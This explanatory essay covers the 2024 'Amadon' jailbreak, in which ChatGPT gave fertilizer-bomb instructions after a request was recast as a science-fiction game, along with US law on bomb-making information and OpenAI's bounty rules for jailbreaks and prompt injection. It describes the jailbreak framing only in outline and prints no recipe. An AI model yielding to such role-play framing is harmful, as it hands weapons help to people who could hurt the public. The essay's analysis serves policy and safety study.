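# The "Amadon" ChatGPT jailbreak of September 2024 and the question of chatbot help for bomb makers

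## Bomb-making instructions and the law before ChatGPT

In September 2024, the technology news site TechCrunch reported that a hacker using the name Amadon had got OpenAI's ChatGPT to give instructions for a fertilizer bomb by presenting the request as part of a science-fiction game. ChatGPT normally refuses such requests, and GZERO's *An explosive ChatGPT hack* quotes one of its refusals.

A fertilizer bomb is a homemade bomb, or improvised explosive device (IED), whose main explosive is made from farm fertilizer. It became the standard example of a dangerous recipe because Timothy McVeigh used one in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995, destroying much of a federal office building and killing 168 people. Within hours, someone had posted instructions for a similar bomb on the Internet, according to *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a legal study by Congress's research staff, the Congressional Research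 Service. The bombing therefore started an argument about publishing such instructions as well as about terrorism.

### Feinstein, Tuerkheimer and the library

A Senate subcommittee took up the question on 11 May 1995, less than a month after the attack. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California wanted limits on what people could post. The Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution* quotes her telling the hearing that there was "a difference between free speech and teaching someone how to kill". She answered the objection that anyone can learn to make a bomb from an encyclopedia by saying that an encyclopedia informs, while some of the online material instructs. She also worried that a computer could spread instructions within minutes.

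Frank Tuerkheimer, a University of Wisconsin law professor and former federal prosecutor, thought a ban would be futile. He said terrorists were unlikely to look online, where the authorities might trace them, and would go to a library instead. He pointed to a Department of Agriculture manual on removing tree stumps with explosives and a long *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry on how manufacturers make them. The stump manual is a problem for Feinstein's distinction, because it is practical instruction in the ordinary sense and nobody was proposing to ban it.

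Tuerkheimer predicted that bombers would avoid the Internet, but case files soon showed that this was wrong. Tuerkheimer also claimed that a ban would leave bombers with plenty of other sources, which doesn't depend on that prediction.

Feinstein's first draft would have punished anyone who had reason to know that the information they distributed could be used to make a bomb. Don Haines of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that this would catch newspapers for describing the Oklahoma City bomb, as the Reporters Committee's *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995) recounts. The Senate passed a narrower version that June that required the distributor to intend or know of a criminal use. Haines preferred this version but still thought that it attacked speech instead of action, and that it was unnecessary because conspiracy law already forbade helping someone commit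 a crime. House and Senate negotiators then took the provision out of the 1996 antiterrorism act and ordered the Attorney General to study the matter.

### The Justice Department's study

The US Department of Justice (1997) issued the study that April. Its lawyers had worked on it with investigators from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF). They easily established that bomb-making instructions were widely available. A cursory search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely devoted to making bombs and other weapons, all open to any reader. The FBI's explosives unit held some 48 underground titles that anyone could have bought. A single website offered more than 110 texts. Manuals for soldiers, farmers and road engineers contained equally useful material. The committee considered whether printing titles and extracts in its report might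 help a bomber, and decided that this would add no risk.

It was harder to establish whether bombers had used any of this material. ATF counted at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996 in which investigators recovered bomb-making literature that the suspects had got from the Internet. A suspect may own a manual he never followed, and the committee called such finds circumstantial evidence, though often strong. A few cases had more direct evidence. One suspect in Topeka, Kansas, admitted building his bomb from a *Reader's Digest* article about the murder of a federal judge. His confession is about the best causal evidence in the study, and Feinstein's first draft might have covered a family magazine of that kind.

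Nobody could say how many bombings the literature had caused. The FBI had recorded an almost fourfold rise in bombing incidents between 1984 and 1994, but its survey did not examine whether published instructions were linked to them. The committee conceded that it had no data on what share of the rise, if any, came from such instructions. The FBI and ATF nonetheless expected the material to keep playing a significant role. Their investigators' experience gives this judgment some weight, but it rested on case files with no comparison group.

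The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press, ruled out a general ban. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A published manual hardly ever meets that test. Separate rules protect the instructions themselves, because the government can seldom punish people for publishing true information that they obtained lawfully, and almost never when the information is already public. Congress was not going to ban the *Britannica*, so the department found it hard to imagine a court allowing a ban on other publications, which gave Tuerkheimer's practical objection a constitutional basis.

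Speech that forms part of a crime does not have this protection. The department gave the example of a bank's blueprint. An architecture professor may give it to students, but a person who gives it to robbers to help them becomes an accomplice once they rob the bank, even if he copied it from a textbook.

The difficult case lay in between, with a publisher who wants to help criminals but doesn't know which readers they are. At the time, the families of three murder victims were suing the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the killer had followed. For the purposes of the motion, the publisher accepted that it had intended criminals to use the book. The trial court still ruled for the publisher in 1996, and the department thought the court was wrong to treat intent as irrelevant. An appeals court revived the suit later in 1997. The publisher then settled for an undisclosed sum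 in the millions, according to Noema's *When The AI Says To Kill*, so no jury decided the question. Law teachers still treat it as unsettled. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *American Constitutionalism*, ask students what intent a court may infer from the publication of bomb instructions alone.

### What 18 U.S.C. 842(p) forbids

The department recommended a tighter version of Feinstein's proposal. Congress enacted it in 1999, with little comment, as part of a private bill for the relief of the Kerr-McGee Corporation. House and Senate negotiators had by then stripped earlier versions out of three other bills. The result is subsection (p) of section 842 in title 18 of the US Code, the main body of federal criminal law. As the Congressional Research Service breaks it down, a prosecutor has to prove the following:

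- The offender is a "person", a word that in federal statutes takes in companies as well as individuals.
- The offender taught or demonstrated how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributed information on the subject by any means. Internet distribution almost certainly counts.
- The offender either (A) intended the teaching or information to serve a federal crime of violence, or (B) knew that the person receiving it intended to use it for one.

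The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. An individual also faces a fine of up to $250,000 and an organization up to $500,000. Neither branch requires a bombing to take place.

Branch A requires actual purpose. The department insisted that a court could not infer intent merely because misuse was foreseeable, since every encyclopedia publisher can foresee that some reader will misuse an article on explosives.

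Branch B took more careful drafting. Feinstein's earlier text referred to knowing that a crime would follow, and courts generally take knowledge of a future event to mean near certainty, which prosecutors can rarely prove. The department therefore proposed requiring knowledge of the recipient's present intention instead. In its reading, awareness of a high probability that the recipient intended a crime would be enough, and a distributor would normally have that awareness if a customer announced a criminal plan. A White House summary, the Domestic Policy Council's *Report on Bombmaking Information on the Internet*, noted that the tighter standard was more likely to be constitutional but would allow fewer prosecutions.

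A librarian who lends a blasting manual to a stranger has distributed information about explosives, which satisfies the second element. But branch A does not apply if she doesn't want anyone hurt, and branch B does not apply if she knows nothing of the stranger's plans. This is true even if she is aware that some borrower may someday build a bomb. If the stranger tells her that he means to blow up a courthouse, and she believes him and lends the book anyway, branch B applies, even if many other libraries stock it.

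### The developer of a chatbot

Both branches are still in force, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842*, an unofficial copy of the code from the current Congress. They are hard to apply to a chatbot. The program is neither an individual nor a company, so any defendant would have to be the developer or someone who works there. A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about bombs plainly does not intend bombings, so a case would have to rest on knowledge. If the asker hides his criminal purpose or has none, the company does not know of one and is in the same position as the librarian.

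If the asker does state a plan and the chatbot answers, it is an open question whether the company knows what its customer intends. The conversation is stored on the company's servers, but perhaps no employee has read it. A corporation ordinarily knows things through its people, and the statute was written when a person was behind every sale or posting. The case for knowledge would look much stronger if an automated filter flagged the conversation, a member of staff read it, and the company went on serving the account. A company that arranged never to look might face an argument about wilful blindness, the doctrine that treats deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it. GZERO, writing about the 2024 incident, called liability for such instructions unclear, and on these facts that seems right.

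General criminal law gives developers considerable protection. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that a person who helps with another's crime is usually guilty only if he meant the crime to succeed. One of its examples is Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose officers went to prison or pleaded guilty after its staff edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past moderation.

 

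The government dropped its case against FedEx four days into the trial, although the indictment alleged that the company had kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, and his speech does not bind courts.

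That reassurance only partly applies to 842(p), because the cases on helping with a crime depend on the helper's purpose, whereas branch B requires only knowledge of one recipient's plan. Just Security also raises the possibility that courts will treat an AI system's acts like those of an employee, for which companies have been criminally liable since a 1909 Supreme Court decision. A court that did so might have to decide whether telling the chatbot something counts as telling the company.

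Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is investigating OpenAI over allegations that the accused in a shooting had asked ChatGPT about weapons, timing and location. The law firm Jones Walker considers this one of the first public attempts by a US state to explore an AI developer's criminal liability for a user's violence, and says the main difficulty is proving the developer's intent. Uthmeier also sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and filed again in September, seeking to restrain its development work, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026).

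The same month, Florida's attorney general proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that existing law may not clearly cover such cases. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, asks more broadly whether concepts of guilt that depend on human intent can apply to a machine that helps without intending anything. None of this settles the federal question, since the Florida investigation concerns a shooting and 842(p) concerns explosives and weapons of mass destruction.

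### How a chatbot differs from a manual

A manual is the same for every reader, and a reader who gets stuck can't ask it for help. According to the 1997 study, a member of an online newsgroup complained in August 1996 that a posted recipe had nearly maimed him, and another member mocked him for it. Others who asked questions got detailed replies within a day. So people could ask follow-up questions about explosives long before chatbots, but they had to ask in public and hope that a stranger who knew the subject would answer. A chatbot replies at once and can explain the same step again in simpler terms.

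GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that the information is often already online, and that the danger lies in giving people the help they have lacked in acting on it. This is a plausible reply to Tuerkheimer, whose library had the books but no one to explain them. It leaves open how much difference such help makes to someone trying to build a bomb.

The other difference, which has the opposite implication, is that anyone who obtains a manual can read it. The Justice Department defended branch B partly because a distributor would have to turn away only the particular person who posed an apparent risk and could go on publishing to everyone else. A chatbot's developer can make a similar choice about every request, although it often knows less about the person asking than a shopkeeper would.

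Safeguards against harmful answers include refusals that the developer has trained into the model, filters on what users type and what the model produces, and account suspensions. A jailbreak, such as Amadon's science-fiction game, is a way of wording requests that gets a chatbot to produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse.

Uplift is the extra chance of success, or the time saved, that a chatbot gives a person compared with other sources. Researchers can look for it by comparing people who have the chatbot with a control group who do not. A successful jailbreak may provide no uplift, because the same information may be in any large library. A chatbot might also provide uplift without a jailbreak, by answering innocent-looking questions that its developer never meant to block.

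## September 2024: what Amadon obtained and what the expert judged

TechCrunch published its story on 12 September 2024, after its reporter Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai interviewed Amadon. Over the following days, other outlets mostly repeated TechCrunch's reporting without adding their own, so their matching accounts of the conversation do not independently confirm it. Their accounts of what the expert concluded differ more.

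### The conversation

*Hacker tricked ChatGPT into providing detailed instructions to make a homemade bomb* (Paganini, 2024) describes Amadon as a hacker and artist. Amadon first asked ChatGPT for detailed instructions for a fertilizer bomb like the one used in Oklahoma City, and ChatGPT refused. Amadon then presented the request as part of a science-fiction game, and ChatGPT began to answer over a series of linked prompts.

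According to Deccan Herald, ChatGPT listed materials in its early answers and said they could make a powerful explosive for mines, traps or IEDs. This claim does not show that the recipe works. Amadon had first asked about a fertilizer bomb, but as he kept asking, the answers became more specific. NDTV reports that they went on to cover minefields and explosives in the style of the Claymore, a military mine.

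Amadon also told TechCrunch that the jailbreak could "completely break all the guardrails" and that there was then no limit to what a user could ask. These broader claims may be true, but every example in the coverage concerns explosives. Confirming them would require tests on other forbidden subjects, and no outlet reports any.

People had gotten bomb-making advice out of ChatGPT before. The Times' *ChatGPT bot tricked into giving bomb-making instructions, say developers* (2022) reported a similar case soon after the chatbot's release in November 2022. TechCrunch went further by asking an explosives expert to read ChatGPT's answers to Amadon.

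### Publication and OpenAI's silence

Amadon reported the jailbreak to OpenAI the week before the story appeared, according to Inside Telecom's *Amadon Hacker to Bypass ChatGPT to Create Homemade Bomb*, and the company rejected the report under its bug bounty program because it was a model safety issue. It is unclear how Amadon and TechCrunch came into contact. He may have gone to the press because of the rejection, or he may already have been talking to the reporter.

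OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for comment when the story was published, and GZERO also reported that the company made no comment, so OpenAI has not said publicly whether its staff reproduced the conversation or changed anything because of it. ChatGPT refused to answer GZERO's own question, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI changed anything, because ChatGPT had also refused Amadon's direct request.

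None of the coverage names the version of the model. It cannot have been o1-preview, because OpenAI released that model on the day TechCrunch published, and Amadon had already sent in the report by then. It was most likely GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI's *A new series of reasoning models for solving hard problems*, the announcement of o1-preview, reports that GPT-4o scored 22 out of 100 on one of the company's hardest jailbreak tests, while o1-preview scored 84. If Amadon was using GPT-4o, it is not very surprising that a persistent user got through, and the conversation is poor evidence about o1-preview, let alone later models.

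### Amadon's account of the motive

In a quotation printed by NDTV, Amadon compares getting around ChatGPT's safeguards to "working through an interactive puzzle" and describes the aim as "a strategic dance with the AI" rather than a conventional hack. Apostol (2024), in *Hacker Bypasses ChatGPT’s Security to Generate Explosive Device Instructions*, sums this up as an intellectual challenge.

Amadon's conduct fits this motive, though nobody else can confirm it. Someone who wanted a bomb would have had little reason to tell OpenAI about the conversation, and even less to tell a reporter. Money could have played some part, since bug bounty programs pay for the reports they accept, but no outlet reports that Amadon asked for payment.

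Amadon spoke of pushing boundaries "without crossing them", but getting the instructions after ChatGPT had refused his first request looks a lot like crossing one. It probably wasn't a crime under section 842(p), however, because someone who solves a puzzle and passes the result to a journalist does not intend a bombing and has no reason to think that the journalist intends one.

### Taulbee's work on fertilizer

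Retired University of Kentucky researcher Darrell Taulbee read ChatGPT's answers for TechCrunch as its expert and replied by email. He had spent years trying to make fertilizer bombs harder to build.

*Defusing Terrorism*, Worley's profile in a university magazine from the summer of 2008, describes how this began. Taulbee had worked at the university's Center for Applied Energy Research since 1980. On the night of the Oklahoma City bombing, he watched the news coverage in an airport on his way home from a meeting about coal ash. People at the meeting had discussed how the by-products of burning coal could alter other materials, and he wondered whether these by-products could make ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer McVeigh had used, less explosive. Farmers preferred ammonium nitrate to the alternatives, so he wanted a version they could keep using.

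Taulbee proposed coating the fertilizer particles with fly ash, a powder produced when power stations burn coal. An explosion happens in very fast stages, each of which must release enough energy to keep the next one going. He expected the coating to absorb and dilute so much of this energy that the explosion would die out.

The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the early research. Taulbee prepared test charges with coatings of different thicknesses, and uncoated ones for comparison. Tom Thurman, a retired FBI explosives expert, set them off, mostly at an abandoned log yard on land Taulbee leased near his family's farm. A high-speed camera recorded how far each explosion had spread after ten milliseconds, and Taulbee compared the damage to the steel containers. He found that a 15 percent coating was enough to stop the explosion. After one test, some of the fertilizer lay unexploded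 on the ground.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had earlier concluded that ammonium nitrate needed about 20 percent of an additive. Taulbee was pleased to need less, because a thinner coating would cost less to manufacture. Early field tests also suggested that the coated fertilizer still released nitrogen in a way that suited crops. These were his own results, and in 2008 he was still arranging for the FBI, the ATF and a university in New Mexico to check them.

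Taulbee patented the method in *Reducing Explosive Potential of Ammonium Nitrate* (2010), and the University of Kentucky's *Researcher Receives Four Awards, Totals $1.3 Million* (2011) records another $410,000 for the fertilizer project. The other three awards, more than two thirds of the total, were for processing coal and biomass.

Taulbee was an energy researcher who had come to know one explosive material very well. He was well placed to judge whether a mixture based on this fertilizer would explode, because his experiments had tested that. He was less obviously qualified to judge a complete device, because Thurman had handled the detonations and none of Taulbee's published work concerns landmines. His research also gave him no special knowledge of what an untrained person could do with written instructions, or of what that person could find without ChatGPT.

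### Three claims about the instructions

The coverage attributes three different claims to Taulbee or to an unnamed expert.

The first claim is that the instructions were largely accurate. NDTV and Apostol both attribute this judgment of the fertilizer bomb instructions to Taulbee by name. It is the best supported claim and falls within his expertise. The word "largely" implies that he saw some errors or gaps, but no outlet reports what they were. They could matter a good deal, because a beginner would follow a mistake that an expert would notice. Inside Telecom omits "largely" and reports that Taulbee confirmed the information was correct.

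The second claim is that the instructions could produce something that explodes, and its wording varies most. InfoKomputer's *manfaatkan celah ai hacker ini minta chatgpt berikan cara bikin bom*, an Indonesian article, quotes Taulbee as saying that some of the steps could produce a mixture that can explode. Deccan Herald reports that an unnamed expert agreed the text could help someone design a "detonatable product". Paganini writes that an unnamed explosives expert confirmed that the instructions could enable the creation of a bomb. Apostol writes that unnamed "experts", in the plural, confirmed that there was enough information for working devices.

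These versions do not all make the same claim, because an explosive mixture is only part of a bomb. InfoKomputer translated Taulbee's words into Indonesian, so one shouldn't read much into "some" and "could". But he is the only person named in any of these versions, and he describes a mixture, which is what his research equipped him to assess. According to the paraphrases, ChatGPT's instructions were viable, meaning that an expert thought they could lead to a working device. In his own words, as InfoKomputer gives them, Taulbee vouched for the explosive but not necessarily for the rest of the bomb.

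The third claim is that the text was too sensitive to publish. Inside Telecom quotes Taulbee as calling it "too much information to be released publicly". GBHackers' *Hacker Tricks ChatGPT to Get Details for Making Homemade Bombs* also attributes this concern to him, while Deccan Herald attributes it to the unnamed expert.

| Outlet | Largely accurate | Could produce something explosive | Too sensitive to publish |
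|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV | Taulbee | Not included | Not included |
| Apostol | Taulbee | "Experts": a device | Not included |
| Inside Telecom | Taulbee, without "largely" | Taulbee: a usable explosive | Taulbee |
| GBHackers | Taulbee, without "largely" | "Experts": a detonatable product | Taulbee |
| InfoKomputer | No one named | Taulbee: a mixture | Unnamed expert |
| Deccan Herald | Not included | Unnamed expert: a detonatable product | Unnamed expert |
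| Paganini | Not included | Unnamed expert: a bomb | Unnamed expert |

The unnamed expert is very probably Taulbee, since no outlet names anyone else. The plural "experts" looks like loose paraphrase, so the different versions are not good evidence that several specialists examined the text.

The claim about sensitivity also differs in kind from the other two, because the decision to publish a text depends partly on what is already public, while whether a mixture explodes is a question of chemistry. The Justice Department's committee faced a similar decision in 1997. Taulbee may have considered other published sources, but in the coverage he comments only on what he read.

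### Limits of the evidence

The evidence consists of one user's conversation and one named expert's reading of it. Nobody built anything from ChatGPT's answers, compared them with what a search engine would have found, or published the transcript.

TechCrunch could hardly have avoided two of these limits. Building a bomb to check a recipe would have been dangerous and, for a news site, almost certainly illegal. Taulbee and Thurman's earlier work shows that qualified people can test explosives lawfully, but they had federal money and a remote site, and they were studying how to prevent explosions. Publishing the transcript would have given every reader the instructions. Without it, though, outsiders can't check Taulbee's judgment or find out which parts of the text were wrong.

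The other gaps were easier to fill. A second expert, ideally someone who had investigated real bombs, could have read the same text in confidence and assessed the parts outside Taulbee's field. Amadon or the reporter could also have repeated the conversation several times to see how often the jailbreak worked, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompts. No outlet reports how many attempts Amadon made.

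The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with other sources, without which the story contains no evidence of uplift. A news site could not have organized a proper trial with a control group in a week. For a rough comparison, though, the reporter could have spent an afternoon with a search engine and sent Taulbee the results alongside ChatGPT's answers, without telling him which was which. The search would probably have turned up something, since bomb-making texts were already easy to find online in 1997. If Taulbee had rated the two about equally, the jailbreak would have been an embarrassment for OpenAI but not much help to a bomber. If he had found ChatGPT's version clearer or more complete, that would have been some evidence of uplift, although a retired researcher's opinion of which text is clearer is an imperfect guide to what would help a beginner.

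## OpenAI's reply and its rules for reporting jailbreaks, 2023 to 2026

Amadon sent the jailbreak to OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws in the company's products. The reply was that the problem concerned model safety and did not meet the program's criteria, a reason that had been in its published rules for 17 months. Outlets differ slightly on who rejected the report. Inside Telecom attributes the rejection to OpenAI, while Paganini writes that Bugcrowd, the company that runs the program for OpenAI, invited Amadon to use a different channel. Both could be right, since Bugcrowd handles submissions under OpenAI's rules.

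### The rules of April 2023

OpenAI opened a bug bounty program on 11 April 2023 to pay for reports of security flaws in its software, such as exposed access keys. Rewards ranged from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023).

TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the rule that later applied to Amadon. Problems with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope", and so earned no reward, unless they also had a security effect that someone could directly verify. A trick that made ChatGPT describe a bomb could not meet this condition, though one that made it reveal another customer's data might have. OpenAI calls a fault in what a model says or agrees to do a model safety issue, as opposed to a flaw in the software around it. It asked people to report these issues on a separate form, which offered no bounty, so that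 its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

The rejection therefore followed the rules, which required OpenAI to reject the report whether or not the instructions worked. It is not evidence that OpenAI thought the instructions were harmless.

The program also forbade researchers to disclose the flaws they submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget this was "shortsighted". She said the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements when pay isn't guaranteed, and that the public should know about problems a company chooses not to fix. Secrecy would have been hard to defend in Amadon's case, because OpenAI would have been asking him to keep quiet about something it had declined to treat as a bug.

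### Should a bounty pay for jailbreaks?

OpenAI said it made the exclusion because model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address.

This position has considerable merit. When a website fails to check a password, an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and confirm that the attack no longer works. A model's refusals come from training, so there is no faulty line to correct. If OpenAI blocks one wording, a user can try another, and it may be impossible to say whether the second wording exposes a new weakness or the same one. A bounty for each successful wording would attract thousands of near-duplicates and pay people to produce bomb recipes. A model crudely fixed to refuse anything resembling Amadon's game would also refuse novelists and chemistry students.

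These are arguments against paying a fixed price for every jailbreak, not against paying for some of them or having a serious process for receiving reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, argues for such a process. It calls on AI companies to accept reports on a much wider range of flaws than security bugs, and to protect researchers who act in good faith from legal action. A report can be valuable even if nobody can fix the problem that week, because the company learns that a safeguard is weaker than it thought. If the same jailbreak works on competitors' models, those companies need to know too, and they won't learn of it from a report sent privately to one company.

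A researcher who gets no money, no credit and perhaps no answer for reporting a jailbreak can go to a journalist instead. Amadon had little reason under OpenAI's rules to avoid TechCrunch, whatever his motive for going there.

OpenAI's later documents weaken its original argument. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks from its models, lists evidence that could show that safeguards against malicious users work, including results from public jailbreak bounties and the time the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak. So by April 2025 OpenAI thought it could patch at least some jailbreaks, and that paying outsiders to look for them could produce useful evidence.

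### The biology bounties

Three months later OpenAI started paying for jailbreaks, but only those involving biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced on 17 July, covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote ten questions on these dangers that the model should refuse to answer. Entrants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get all ten answered from a fresh conversation. The first to find one would earn $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

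This design avoids most of the trouble with duplicates because only the first complete success earns the main prize, and the fixed questions give everyone the same definition of success. It also focuses on universal jailbreaks, which would help an attacker most. A person trying to make a weapon will have many questions, and without a universal jailbreak he would have to find a new trick for each one.

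OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), announced on 5 September, offered the same prizes for jailbreaking the company's new main model. It also required that the prompt not set off OpenAI's moderation, so entrants now had to get past both the model's training and the monitoring around it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened on 23 April 2026 and was narrower. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had five questions, all on biology, instead of ten, and no longer offered the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. Without knowing how hard the questions were, one can't say whether having fewer of them made the challenge easier.

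On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this contest into an ongoing private program and doubled the main reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope, with later models to follow.

Entrants to all of these programs need OpenAI's approval and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. For the 2025 contests and the April 2026 contest, the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. Moussouris's objection therefore applies more strongly to them than to the original bounty. There is a good reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret, but outsiders will learn whether anyone won, and how quickly, only if OpenAI tells them.

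### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks that do not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The original program continued, and had by then paid rewards for 409 security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

The new program would seem to be the obvious place for a report like Amadon's, but OpenAI again declared jailbreaks out of scope and referred researchers to its occasional private contests. What it would pay for falls under three headings:

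- Harmful behavior by AI agents, including cases where an attacker's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do damage.
- Leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning.
- Ways around the company's controls on accounts, such as evading a ban.

The hijacked agents are a problem for OpenAI's 2023 argument. This kind of attack, known as prompt injection, works through the wording of a text, as a jailbreak does. Attackers can reword it endlessly, so no single patch will stop every version. OpenAI dealt with the attack's uncertain results by requiring that it work at least half the time, and it could set a similar threshold for jailbreaks. The two seem to differ mainly in who gets hurt. Prompt injection harms a customer who has done nothing wrong, while a jailbreak gives a customer something he asked for, and any harm to others depends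 on what he later does with it.

The rules also contain a clause that might make some jailbreaks eligible for rewards. OpenAI may reward flaws outside its three headings, case by case, if they open a direct path to "user harm" and if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The rules exclude ways around its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as a jailbreak that produces information "easily findable via search engines".

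These sentences are not entirely consistent. If every jailbreak is out of scope, excluding the trivial ones separately is unnecessary. A researcher could argue that a serious jailbreak could still qualify under the case-by-case clause, and the wording allows OpenAI to agree.

### Amadon's report under each set of rules

Suppose that on each of these dates someone had brought OpenAI a conversation of several prompts that got a fertilizer bomb recipe out of the then-current version of ChatGPT, along with an expert's opinion that the recipe was largely accurate.

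| Rules | What could earn a reward | Would the report qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, April 2023 (the reason given in September 2024) | Security flaws | No. It concerns only the content of a response |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Answers to ten biological and chemical questions | No. Wrong subject and probably wrong model |
| GPT-5, September 2025 | The same, without setting off moderation | No. Wrong subject |
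| Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Agent, proprietary-information and account flaws; others case by case | Probably not |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Answers to five biology questions in Codex | No. Wrong subject and wrong product |
| Continuing bio program, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak on biology | No. Wrong subject |

Amadon might have done better with his method than with the recipe. If he was right that the method worked on any subject, and it still worked in 2025, he could have applied to test it on the ten questions. He had needed a series of prompts, so the $10,000 prize would have been the more realistic target. Entering would also have tested his claim properly.

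Only the Safety Bug Bounty entry in the table calls for much judgment. A bomb recipe is more serious than rude language, OpenAI's other example of a trivial jailbreak. "User harm" is an odd description of a bombing, since most victims would not have been using ChatGPT, but OpenAI could read the phrase generously. The requirement for discrete remediation steps, a milder form of the 2023 objection, is harder to meet. Amadon could have suggested that ChatGPT check its answers for bomb instructions regardless of the surrounding story, which is a sensible aim but hardly a discrete fix.

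Taulbee's opinion would not have answered the point about search engines. For that, Amadon would have needed a comparison with search results, which nobody made, and he might well have lost.

This test makes some sense, because a jailbreak that only repeats the first page of search results gives a bomber little help. But it is a test of information, and OpenAI's wording has no obvious place for help in using that information, which is what worries GNET. A better test would be whether the whole conversation gave the user more than a search would have, though this would take longer and cost more to judge.

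Meanwhile, the rewards for security flaws have grown much faster. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that since November an exceptional finding can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, and $172,000 in total. The announcement concerned software vulnerabilities, and Pogorelec's account describes no change in how OpenAI treats jailbreaks. A person who can find both kinds of flaw has a clear financial reason to look for software vulnerabilities.

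### Explosives and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's choice to pay for jailbreaks involving biological threats but not explosives matches its Preparedness Framework. The tracked categories in the April 2025 version are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For these three, the company sets danger thresholds and promises safeguards before release. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in a secondary group for further research. The document does not mention conventional explosives. A chemical weapon usually means one that poisons people, though one could argue that a fertilizer bomb is also a chemical threat.

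The earlier beta version did not fill this gap either. In it, OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, groups the same four into one of its main risk categories.

A risk must meet five criteria to become a tracked category, and ordinary bombs clearly fail the one on severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Oklahoma City bomb, among the worst of its kind, did far less harm than that.

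The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with the tools available in, for example, 2021. McVeigh built his bomb long before then, but OpenAI also counts a harm as new if AI makes it achievable for a kind of attacker who could not have managed it before. Explosives could therefore meet this criterion if chatbots let complete beginners build large bombs, but they would still fail the severity criterion.

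The framework's commitments do not extend to explosives. It sets no threshold at which a model's knowledge of bombs becomes dangerous, and it does not require OpenAI to show that its models will keep refusing bomb requests from a determined user. Leaving out ordinary bombs is reasonable in a policy about catastrophes. OpenAI notes that its other safeguards address many lesser harms, and ChatGPT did refuse Amadon's first request.

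This may change, as OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) to develop the framework further. It cited cyberattacks and the control of its own models as reasons, so explosives do not look like a priority. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still judging a new model by the existing framework.

### The limits of October 2026

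OpenAI has done more about weapons through its rules for ChatGPT's answers. On 30 October 2026 it announced new limits, to take effect over the following weeks. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless.

ChatGPT will give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks. It will not reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how he obtained them. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognize warning signs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a blog's summary of the announcement, ChatGPT will answer adults' other questions about weapons more cautiously when their recent chats contain signs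 of possible violence.

Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. The company also reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. These referrals are relevant to the legal question of what a developer knows about its customers, because OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing about a plan it has reported to the police.

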